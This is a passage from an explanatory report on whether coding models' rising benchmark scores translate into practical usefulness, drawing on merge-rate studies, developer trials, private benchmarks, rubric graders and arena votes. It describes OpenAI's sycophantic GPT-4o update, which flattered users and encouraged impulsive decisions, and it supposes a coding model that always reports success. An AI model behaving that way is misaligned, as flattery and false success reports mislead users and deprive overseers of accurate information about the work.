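Hua also compared the pull requests developers made in the week before a new Claude model came out with those they made in the week after, for developers who moved to the new model at its release. Because these developers chose to switch, the comparison is weaker evidence that the model caused any differences. But it covers more people, with 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests across five upgrades.

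| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-bench Pro (points) | Change in merge rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | −4.1 | −9.7 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 | −1.9 to +1.6 |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 | −2.3 to +0.7 |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 | −5.9 to +2.6 |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 | −7.8 to +0.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 to 5 (not pooled) | 5.1 | +1.8 | −0.6 to +4.3 |

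Pooling the first five gives a change of −0.9 points, with an interval of −1.9 to +0.2. Hua left out the Sonnet 4.6 upgrade because a planned side analysis required developers who had contributed to projects where they had no official role, and too few of those who switched had done so.

Hua also counted each developer's merged pull requests per week, using the five pooled upgrades and one from February. Developers who switched had 2.4% more merged than those who did not (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

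All five pooled estimates are negative, but developers who kept their old model also had slightly lower merge rates after most of the releases. Adjusting for this changes the pooled estimate to −1.1 points and widens the interval to between −3.1 and +0.9. The Opus 4.7 release also coincided with a fault in Claude Code that affected both the old model and the new one. Comparing pull requests only within the same developer and project gives a statistically significant fall of 1.2 points (−2.3 to −0.02), but this version of the analysis does not adjust for the general fall in merge rates.

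### What merged pull requests can't show

In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical pull request was merged within half an hour. A merge therefore shows that the developer considered the work finished, a much lower standard than the independent review in METR's study of maintainers.

The merge rate also had little room to rise. In the week before an upgrade, developers who were about to switch got 94.5% of their pull requests merged, and 83.8% of these developers got every one merged. If a better model had gotten a fifth of the unmerged pull requests merged, the merge rate would have risen by only 1.1 points. The suspension analysis is too imprecise to detect such a change. The upgrade analysis is precise enough, but some pull requests go unmerged for reasons no model can fix, such as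 a change of plan.

Hua tried several measures with more room for improvement. About three-quarters of the pull requests were merged within an hour, and that share did not change with access to Fable 5 or after the upgrades. Among developers with at least one unmerged pull request before an upgrade, the change in merge rate was 1.3 points lower for those who switched than for those who didn't (−6.9 to +4.3).

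The weekly count of merged pull requests has no upper limit, so it is the measure least open to the objection that there was no room to improve. But the estimate isn't precise enough to detect the gain one might expect. Hua cites an experiment by Merali in which each year of model progress cut the time people needed for assigned professional tasks by about 8%. Most of the upgrades came one and a half to three months apart, so at that rate each would save only 1 or 2% of a developer's time. The estimate's interval, −4.9% to +10.2%, is too wide to distinguish such a gain from none.

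The count of merged pull requests might leave out other benefits. If a new model finishes a job in one hour instead of three, and the developer spends the extra time in meetings, the count stays the same. It also treats hard and easy tasks alike. Hua found no sign that developers gave new models harder work, since the length of descriptions, the number of files mentioned and the share of new features changed little, but these are crude measures of difficulty.

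The evidence on quality is also limited. The share of pull requests that failed at least one automated check rose by 0.3 percentage points after an upgrade (−1.4 to +2.0), so the newer models' changes broke builds and tests about as often as before. Developers reverted 0.3% of the merged pull requests from Fable 5 users within 30 days, too few to compare models. Neither measure covers readability, and nobody outside the projects judged the code.

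Hua's explanation is that the older model could already do most of the tasks developers hand over. In an Anthropic survey of 132 engineers and researchers that Hua cites, more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, and they mostly delegated tasks that were easy to check. If Hua is right, a model could be much better at hard problems without affecting merges until developers start giving it those problems. But the null result would also appear if the higher scores reflected only skill at benchmarks, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

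The title *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The data rule out a large rise in the merge rate and make it unlikely that weekly merged work rose by much more than 10%. Smaller gains in output remain possible, as do large gains in time saved, the difficulty of the work or its quality.

At most, the study suggests that the models' usefulness rose less than their scores. Scores rose by 5 to 18 points while merges barely changed, which would suggest such a gap if merges captured most of a model's value. The study doesn't show that the models became less useful, because merges, failed checks and reversals did not clearly worsen.

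### Getting an agent and getting a better one

Studies that compare programmers with and without an AI tool find larger effects, but the earliest trial with current-style assistants found the opposite of what its participants expected. *Does AI really make coding faster?* (Davison) describes the trial, which METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When allowed to use AI, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

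Developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. People who use a tool every day can be wrong about whether it helps, which is a reason to be cautious about testimony on either side of the complaint.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In the first trial, the interval was from 2% to 39% more time.

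METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates that allowing for this selection could raise the speed-up to about 20%, under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect.

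The change from slower to faster is mild evidence that AI tools did not get worse in absolute terms over 2025. It does not show how much the models themselves contributed, because developers also got more practice and started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied what happened when Microsoft offered its engineers Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. They predicted how many pull requests early adopters would have merged without the agents, using the output of engineers who never used either tool. They based the prediction on how closely the two groups' output had risen and fallen together over the previous 15 months. The adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted (14.5% to 33.7%). The researchers repeated the calculation with a made-up start date in October 2025,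 when there should have been no effect, and got −1.1%.

The gain lasted. It was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference within the margin of error. These engineers had used AI in their code editors for several years, so the 24% is the benefit of adding a command-line agent to older AI tools. That figure may still be too high, because the engineers chose whether to adopt the agent, and early adopters may have been about to increase their output anyway. The number of merged pull requests also goes up when people split the same work into smaller pieces.

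Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a larger gain in weeks when engineers used Copilot CLI (24.9%) than in weeks when they used Claude Code (11.4%). This is weak evidence about which models are better, because different people used the two tools and the study compared whole products rather than models. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the effect of better models from that of having an agent. It followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. Part of the rise was a company-wide trend, so the researchers' main estimate of the effect of AI use is smaller, a 46% increase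 in output. Two methods that compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted gave estimates of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

Anthropic released three models during the study: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The researchers estimated the jump in output after each release, controlling for how much AI-written code each developer had accumulated. They also added a fake release in August 2025, when no model had come out, and it appeared to raise output as much as the real ones did. The apparent jumps can't be credited to the models, because AI use was growing throughout the company at the same time. The study shows that developers with AI opened more pull requests, but how much a better model contributed can't be determined from it.

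The gain also depended on the project's age. AI adoption raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller rise could have been due to chance. This difference may help explain the result of METR's first trial, whose participants worked on established projects they knew well.

### More code than finished software

Higher output gave reviewers at the same company more code to review. He and his colleagues found that the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Developers did not revert a larger share of changes, so there was no sudden drop in quality, but this measure doesn't capture working code that is hard to maintain.

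*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, the same developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. More new apps reached the app stores, but people did not download or review apps more often.

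Demirer and colleagues explain this with human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that AI can't easily replace the human part. A standard production formula illustrates what this implies. With equal weight on AI effort A and human effort H, it is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

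If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A alone raises output to only 1.21, and no amount of AI can raise it above 1.26 unless people also do more. (The equal weights are an assumption for illustration.)

This suggests another cause, besides training, of a gap between a model's scores and its usefulness. A model could write code as good as its benchmark scores imply and still add little finished software, because people would take as long as before to review code and make decisions. Better scores would then bring little benefit, however well the model was trained, unless it also reduced the human work, for example by making smaller changes that are quicker to review.

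### Why some developers choose cheaper models

In October 2026, The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reported that programmers were losing enthusiasm for the most advanced models. Frontier models' share of AI spending had also fallen that August, from 53% to 45%, according to figures from the financial technology company Ramp cited in Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta’s Muse*.

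Fable 5 lost customers especially fast. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports data from Vercel, whose gateway gives software teams access to many companies' models. Fable 5's share of spending there fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, and nine in ten teams using it cut back. More of these teams moved to Opus 5 than to any other model.

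That move was to a newer model with nearly the same score. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, six weeks after Fable 5. Opus 5 scored 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro, less than a point below Fable 5, and cost about half as much per token.

Price is the most common explanation in other reports too. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) puts the cost of running Fable 5 on an average benchmark task at $3.14, about 50% more than Opus 5 and three times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and that its chief executive said the switch saved millions. According to Mint's *The AI price war is heating up*, companies realised that most tasks didn't always need the most advanced model. Mint also cites Fable 5's safety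 restrictions, which annoyed some users, as another reason.

In Hua's study, 82.3% of the Claude pull requests named Fable 5 before the suspension, and 26.9% did afterward. Access rules may explain some of this drop, since subscribers could use no more than half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July. Anthropic had also released Sonnet 5 the day before access returned. A further third of the pull requests after the suspension did not name any model.

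Developers have also adopted expensive new models quickly. GPT-6 Astra costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet within two days of arriving on Vercel's gateway it made up a third of spending on OpenAI's models. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* reports that a typical model's use on the gateway peaks within four weeks of launch, as teams move on to newer ones.

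If new models were getting worse at ordinary work, developers would probably choose older ones even at the same price. Twiss reported doing so, but the spending figures don't show that developers generally do. The figures fit better with the idea that cheaper models are now good enough for most jobs, so many teams won't pay extra for a higher score. A usefulness gap could explain that choice, but teams would also make it if expensive models were better on hard tasks and most tasks were easy.

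### When the same model seems to get worse

Many complaints concern a model that worked well last month and now makes obvious mistakes. Training can't explain this if the model hasn't changed. Anthropic has published two investigations of such complaints, and both found other causes.

The first concerned August and early September 2025, when three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that Anthropic ran the service on three hardware platforms, which commentators saw as a difficulty in itself. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that the problems users reported "were due to infrastructure bugs alone" and that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand.

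The second investigation followed weeks of complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. Users found the model less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
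- On 26 March, it introduced a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without remembering why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25 words. This made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

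The second of these was caused by the harness, though it could easily be mistaken for a flaw in training. Users described the model as forgetful and repetitive and said it used its tools oddly, which resembles many complaints about RLVR. People who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were based on real problems, although the models weren't the cause.

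Anthropic made the third change, the word limits, partly because the new Opus 4.7 tended to write much more than its predecessor. The complaints were caused by these limits rather than by the verbosity itself. A trait of a new model can therefore lead to worse results indirectly, through the software built around it.

Anthropic's benchmarks also missed the problems at first. Several weeks of internal testing found no problem with the word limits, and only a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' own use initially reproduced the deletion bug. Users can therefore notice a real decline before it appears in a company's scores, even if they are wrong about its cause.

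Both investigations are Anthropic's own accounts of its products. They explain why a model seemed to change after it was released, but they don't explain differences between models, such as the one Twiss found between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

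## How model developers measure practical usefulness

Test scores can miss problems that users notice, as Anthropic learned with Claude Code. Developers of coding models therefore also use benchmarks made from their own work, graders that assess more than test results, votes, data from live products and their staff's impressions. These methods cover more of what programmers care about, but none measures usefulness directly.

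### Benchmarks built from a company's own work

The code editor Cursor offers models from many companies alongside its own series, Composer. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), public benchmark scores often match practical usefulness only loosely, for reasons such as contamination and unnaturally detailed instructions. Cursor therefore built a private benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' coding sessions. Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, explains that a tool traces committed code back to the request that produced it, which pairs a real request with a solution that ended up in a codebase.

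The requests are short, but the changes are large. The median description has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 on public benchmarks. The median reference solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and its counterpart for other programming languages, SWE-bench Multilingual. In one task, an engineer complains that a job reports failure although its second and third attempts succeeded, and points to some code and the production logs. The logs contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a build tool that mistranslated one line, so the error from the first attempt persisted. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes another request that consists of an error trace and the word "fix".

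Such requests allow many valid solutions, so Cursor uses AI agents as graders. It scores code quality, efficiency and the model's behaviour towards the user as well as correctness. Separate evaluations cover ambiguous requests, instruction following, interruptions, and "eager editing", in which a model changes code when it should only answer a question. The main benchmark started with edits, refactoring and bug fixes, and Cursor later added planning, code review, questions about a codebase, instruction following and understanding the user's intent.

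The table shows some of the results that Cursor published with Composer 2, all from its own harness.

| Model | CursorBench (%) | SWE-bench Multilingual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 59.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.4 | 73.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 |

GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.5 by 3 points on the public benchmark and by 15.5 on CursorBench. Jain considers the wider gap an advantage and reports that CursorBench rankings match Cursor's measurements of live use more closely than public rankings do. But a benchmark can also separate models by something that matters little elsewhere, such as how well they use Cursor's harness.

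Composer 2, which Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, gained 25.3 points on Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, but only 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The training may have improved everyday work more than the public benchmark can show. However, Cursor trains its models in its own harness, on tasks chosen to resemble what its users do, so it may also have fitted the model to CursorBench. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, came third on several independent benchmarks but first on CursorBench with all models at their default settings. The CursorBench ranking may be fair for people who work in Cursor, but it is less informative for people who use another product.

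Changes to the benchmark can also make score comparisons misleading. Anthropic reported a score of 72.9% for Claude Fable 5, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 61.3% on version 4.1. The earlier score presumably comes from an earlier version with easier tasks, so the drop may not mean that Fable 5.2 is worse. Jain warns against comparing scores across versions.

The table for version 4.1 also lists the average cost per task. Fable 5.2 cost $48.11 per task at its highest setting. At medium effort, the same model cost $5.01, and Cursor measured its score at 54.2%. Claude Haiku 5.5 at its highest setting scored 48.4% for $1.14, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.9% for $7.60.

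### Turning recorded sessions into graded tasks

Other companies can build such a benchmark from their own records. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes SessionFarmer, a system from ShanghaiTech University and ByteDance that automates most of the work. People rarely state a whole task at once, and the system has to handle this. For example, a developer may ask for a feature, add a condition eight messages later and drop a different one the next day, with unrelated questions in between.

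SessionFarmer first groups commits made close together during the same sessions. A language model discards conversations that did not contribute to the code and divides the rest into episodes with one goal each. An AI agent then rebuilds the project so that it runs offline. Another agent writes a single task description from everything the developer requested or approved, leaving out what the developer later withdrew. The code at the end of the episode serves as the reference solution.

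Few sessions leave behind usable tests, so an agent has to write those too. To check them, SessionFarmer creates broken copies of the reference solution, each violating one requirement, and the tests must reject every copy. A model without access to the tests then attempts the task. The agent that wrote the tests judges whether this attempt is correct, and revises the tests if its judgment differs from the test results.

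Lu, Zeng and colleagues used solutions by GPT-5.6 Terra to check the effect on 30 tasks whose tests had changed in this way. The revised tests rejected 34% of the correct solutions, down from 68%, but they also accepted 24.3% of the incorrect ones, up from 8.1%. On a sample of 50 tasks, SWE-bench Pro's official tests rejected 32.5% of correct solutions and accepted 40% of incorrect ones. GPT-6 Astra labeled the solutions as correct or incorrect, so these rates measure the tests' agreement with another model, not with people.

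The researchers turned 5,851 public sessions into 242 tasks, and 375 sessions from a company's internal project into 56 more. Four engineers who had written the original code reviewed 28 of the internal tasks and accepted every task description they judged. The best combination of model and harness, Kimi K3 in Codex, solved 39.3% of the public tasks per attempt. Over three attempts, it solved 57.3% at least once and 23.8% every time. The last figure matters most to a programmer who wants to hand over a job without checking it closely.

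Tasks from real sessions can still leave out much of ordinary work. SessionFarmer discards changes of fewer than 100 lines, which would exclude the leap-year repair. In 87.6% of the tasks, the description includes requirements that the developer gave only after the opening message. Putting them in one description makes grading fairer, but the model no longer has to ask about them, remember them or adapt when they change.

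### Choosing a benchmark that resembles the work

A team without its own benchmark has to choose a public one, and the labels are a poor guide. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared the reference solutions of 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks in three respects. Spread describes how a change is distributed across files and directories. Centrality describes how much other code depends on the changed code, how many other modules it uses, how often people have modified it and how complex it is. Novelty is the share of changed lines that are additions:

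novelty = lines added / (lines added + lines removed)

If the leap-year repair replaces six lines with six others, its novelty is 0.5. Its spread is low because it affects one file, but its centrality may be high if much of the library relies on the date function.

Every pair of benchmarks differed in at least two of the three respects. For example, FeatBench and FeatureBench are both presented as tests of adding new features, but FeatBench tasks modify existing functions, while FeatureBench removes working code from a project and has the model restore it, so nearly all the changed lines are additions. A good score on FeatureBench is therefore weak evidence that a model can adapt code that other parts of a program already use.

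Shayanfar and colleagues recommend that a team collect changes it has completed, along with the original requests, and calculate the same measures for them. It can then look for benchmarks that contain similar changes, run the model and harness it actually uses on them, and inspect patches that are unusually large or small compared with the reference. The team should also check how much help a benchmark gives, because some supply the names and inputs of the functions to write, which real requests often omit.

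The advice is sensible, but the researchers did not test whether a well-matched benchmark predicts a team's results better than a popular one. All five benchmarks use Python, and the three measures leave out ambiguity, knowledge of the business and the effort of review.

### Checklists in place of tests

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader marks one by one. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, have an AI agent read a project before anyone changes it and write such a list for each task. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. A second model reads a patch and marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is

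score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

A rubric for the leap-year bug might require that the library accept 29 February in leap years (weight 3), that other dates behave as before (3), that the change stay within the date function (2) and that a new test cover the bug (1). A 12-line fix with a test scores 100%. The 90-line rewrite of the module, also with a test, changes code outside the date function and so scores 7/9, or 78%, though it passes the same tests.

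Gerek and colleagues at Faros AI applied their rubrics to 7,291 patches for SWE-bench Verified. When one patch for a task passed the benchmark's tests and another failed, the rubric ranked the passing patch higher about 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A rubric typically cost $0.25 to write and half a cent to apply to a patch. But the researchers compared the scores with test results, not reviewers' opinions, so they showed that rubrics can partly stand in for tests but not that rubrics capture what tests miss. The grader doesn't run the code, and it overlooked some faults that stopped a program from running at all.

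Comparing a grader with human reviewers is difficult because reviewers disagree with each other. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, measured this at Google with Cohen's kappa and a version of it for three raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Three of the researchers each wrote their own rubric and used it to judge 52 patches that had passed their tests. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.31. For comparison, kappa is 0.6 when two reviewers agree on 80% of patches and would agree on half by chance. Among other things, the researchers disagreed about the cause of a bug and about whether unnecessary changes were acceptable. When pairs of them shared a rubric, kappa rose to between 0.53 and 0.84.

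Shi and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric for each bug, which people corrected in 44 of 50 cases. The model used the corrected rubrics to judge 115 patches. Its agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.75 on patches where all three human raters had agreed from the start, and 0.57 on the whole set. It accepted 93% of the valid patches, but people had rejected 35% of the patches it accepted. The bugs were reported by automatic tools that detect problems such as faulty memory use, so what counts as a valid fix is clearer than it is for most requests.

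Agreement between model graders and human developers can be weaker on code quality. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) used 18 model graders, each counting one kind of quality problem. On 100 patches, the correlations between their counts and those of two experienced Java developers ranged from 0.395 to 0.684.

Model graders may also be too lenient. SessionFarmer's tasks come with rubrics for clarity, design and fit with the project, and a model grades each patch three times. Lu, Zeng and colleagues found that this check rejected only 2.1% of the patches that passed the tests on public projects and 12.6% on the company's internal project. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about six in ten AI patches that had passed the tests. The two studies used different tasks and models, and some of METR's patches had functional faults that better tests might have caught. Even so, a difference this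 large suggests that model graders miss problems that maintainers would object to.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark for which maintainers wrote the criteria themselves. It comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each of its 150 tasks. They marked a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse to merge a change that failed it, and a patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Blockers can limit the number of changed lines or which files a model may touch, so a maintainer could rule out the 90-line rewrite. Maintainers also tried to cheat their own rubrics with deliberately poor solutions, and wrote valid alternative solutions to find criteria that were too rigid.

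In one task, the model has to introduce a function that prints all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program prints the right text, but if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, the lines of this one will end up in different places. The maintainer classed this as a flaw that blocks the change from being accepted. Opus 4.8 led the benchmark with 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

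Cognition claims an 81% improvement in accuracy over other benchmarks, but it applies this figure to wrong solutions accepted in one place and to all grading errors in another. It also does not report how often maintainers agree with the finished grader on new patches, the figure that would best support its claim to measure whether a change should be merged.

A rubric can also include qualities that don't count toward the final score. In the test-writing tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), a model grades whether new tests cover the gaps, are in the right place and follow the project's conventions. Only coverage affects the final score, so developers who train for that score may neglect placement and conventions.

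### Votes between anonymous answers

Preference arenas collect human opinions without a rubric. On LMArena, the best-known one, a visitor enters a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. On its scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. For programming, LMArena has visitors compare working web pages and small applications. These votes capture whether the result looks right and does what the visitor tries. Most voters have no reason to read the code, and nobody has to maintain it, so a tangled program can win. Voters also tend to favour longer answers and more elaborate formatting, for which LMArena introduced a statistical correction in 2024.

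A model's LMArena rank can also come from a different version than the one released. In April 2025, Meta advertised that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, but the ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The version Meta released initially ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tightened its rules.

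Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the launch. Picking the highest-scoring of many variants inflates the score even if all of them are equally good. If 27 identical models each receive a rating with a random error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena disputed the study and replied that any company could submit more models. Fresh votes after release would remove the inflation due to luck, but a model that is good at pleasing voters would still score well.

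### What users do with the product

Companies can also test models in live products, where people use them for real work. In an A/B test, the company randomly gives some users the new model and others the old one, then compares the results. Random assignment avoids a problem in Hua's study of Claude upgrades, in which developers had chosen to switch. However, detecting a small difference takes a lot of data. If users keep 70% of a model's edits, detecting a rise to 71% takes about 33,000 edits per group, assuming a 5% significance level, an 80% chance of finding the effect and independent edits. A company with a popular editor can collect that many quickly, but few outside researchers can.

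The results depend on what the company counts. The share of edits that users keep reflects their own judgement, but people also keep code they haven't read. Follow-up complaints reveal failures that a grader missed, but a user who fixes the problem by hand never complains. Retention, the share of users who come back, depends on price, habit and whether an employer pays, as well as on usefulness.

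Two of these measures can favour different models. Suppose two models each receive 100 requests. Model A tries to edit the code for 90 of them. Model B attempts only 50 easy ones and replies that the other 50 are too uncertain.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Edits attempted | 90 | 50 |
| Edits kept | 63 | 45 |
| Share of edits kept | 70% | 90% |
| Jobs finished per 100 requests | 63 | 45 |

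Model B has a higher share of its edits kept, but Model A finishes more jobs. Which one is more useful depends on how much time a rejected edit wastes, which neither measure records. If a kept edit saves 15 minutes and a rejected one wastes 10, Model A saves 675 minutes and Model B saves 625. If a rejected edit wastes more than about 12 minutes, Model B is more useful. A company that tracked only the share of edits kept might release a model that attempts too few edits and believe it had improved the product.

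Jain describes a partial safeguard in which Cursor tracks several signals about interactions and output quality and looks for changes that appear consistently across them. According to Jain, this catches cases where an agent's work satisfies an automatic grader but doesn't help the developer. Cursor also removes one feature at a time in controlled experiments. When it removed its semantic search tool, which finds code by meaning, it found that the tool mattered most for tasks such as answering questions about large codebases.

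### When testers and measurements disagreed

The fullest public account of how a company weighs these kinds of evidence concerns a chatbot. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. The company runs offline evaluations of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, along with safety tests. Experienced staff also talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and an A/B test compares ratings, preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users. The update's offline evaluations looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly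 off, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was poorly suited to catching the problem. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. People may enjoy flattery for a few days before they find it useless or harmful. A coding model that always reports success could likewise do well in a short test.

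Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. That seems right in hindsight, but the testers had not identified the problem either. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and internal testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy. The account also doesn't include how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to judge how much weight a vague impression deserves.

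OpenAI announced that behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality issues, could now block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy to its launch evaluations and describe known limitations when it releases an update. It also planned to let some users try certain models early and give feedback directly.

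### What companies publish at launch

Companies publish benchmark scores for new models and sometimes accounts from selected customers. Anthropic, for example, published an account of how Nate Schmidt, who evaluates models at Cursor, tested Claude Fable 5. The model's CursorBench score was so high that his team suspected cheating. They read its reasoning on the hardest tasks and concluded that the solutions were genuine. Schmidt also had the model land a rocket on the moon in a flight simulator. It succeeded within a couple of hours, while an earlier Claude Opus model had failed after more than twelve.

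Schmidt's account describes things that a score leaves out, such as no longer having to repeat his goals. But he is one experienced user, and Anthropic chose to publish his account as marketing. He uses cheaper models for routine work and recommends Fable for problems with no clear route to a solution, so his praise is weak evidence of how well it handles ordinary tasks.

Companies keep most of the more informative evidence private. Cursor publishes accuracy and cost for each model, but Jain describes its live measurements without giving values. OpenAI named the kinds of data it collects in A/B tests but gave no results for successive models. Cognition does not plan to release FrontierCode's tasks, which helps protect the benchmark from contamination. Live results don't need that protection, although they are commercially sensitive. Without this data, outsiders can't use the best available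 evidence to check whether usefulness has kept up with benchmark scores.

Models with similar benchmark scores can differ in everyday use. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both released on 5 February 2026, scored within a point of each other on CursorBench. In Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026), Lambert writes that he barely looked at the evaluation scores and told the models apart by using them. He considered Codex slightly better at finding and fixing bugs, but he trusted Claude with mundane requests such as tidying a branch and submitting it. On those requests, Codex could skip files or put things in odd places unless he gave it more detailed instructions.

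Lambert did not think the models had become less useful. He writes that earlier Codex versions had regularly failed at basic version control and that the new one was much more capable across a broad range of tasks. He also recalls that Claude 4 brought small benchmark gains in 2025 but a large practical improvement. Still, he thought both companies had sacrificed some ease of use for capability and speed, and both new models sometimes ignored an instruction when he queued several. These are one person's impressions after a few days, and he had been using Claude Code extensively beforehand. He expects that, for months or even years, "consistent testing and clear articulation will be the only way to monitor" progress in coding agents.

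## Training on what users do, and other changes to the reward

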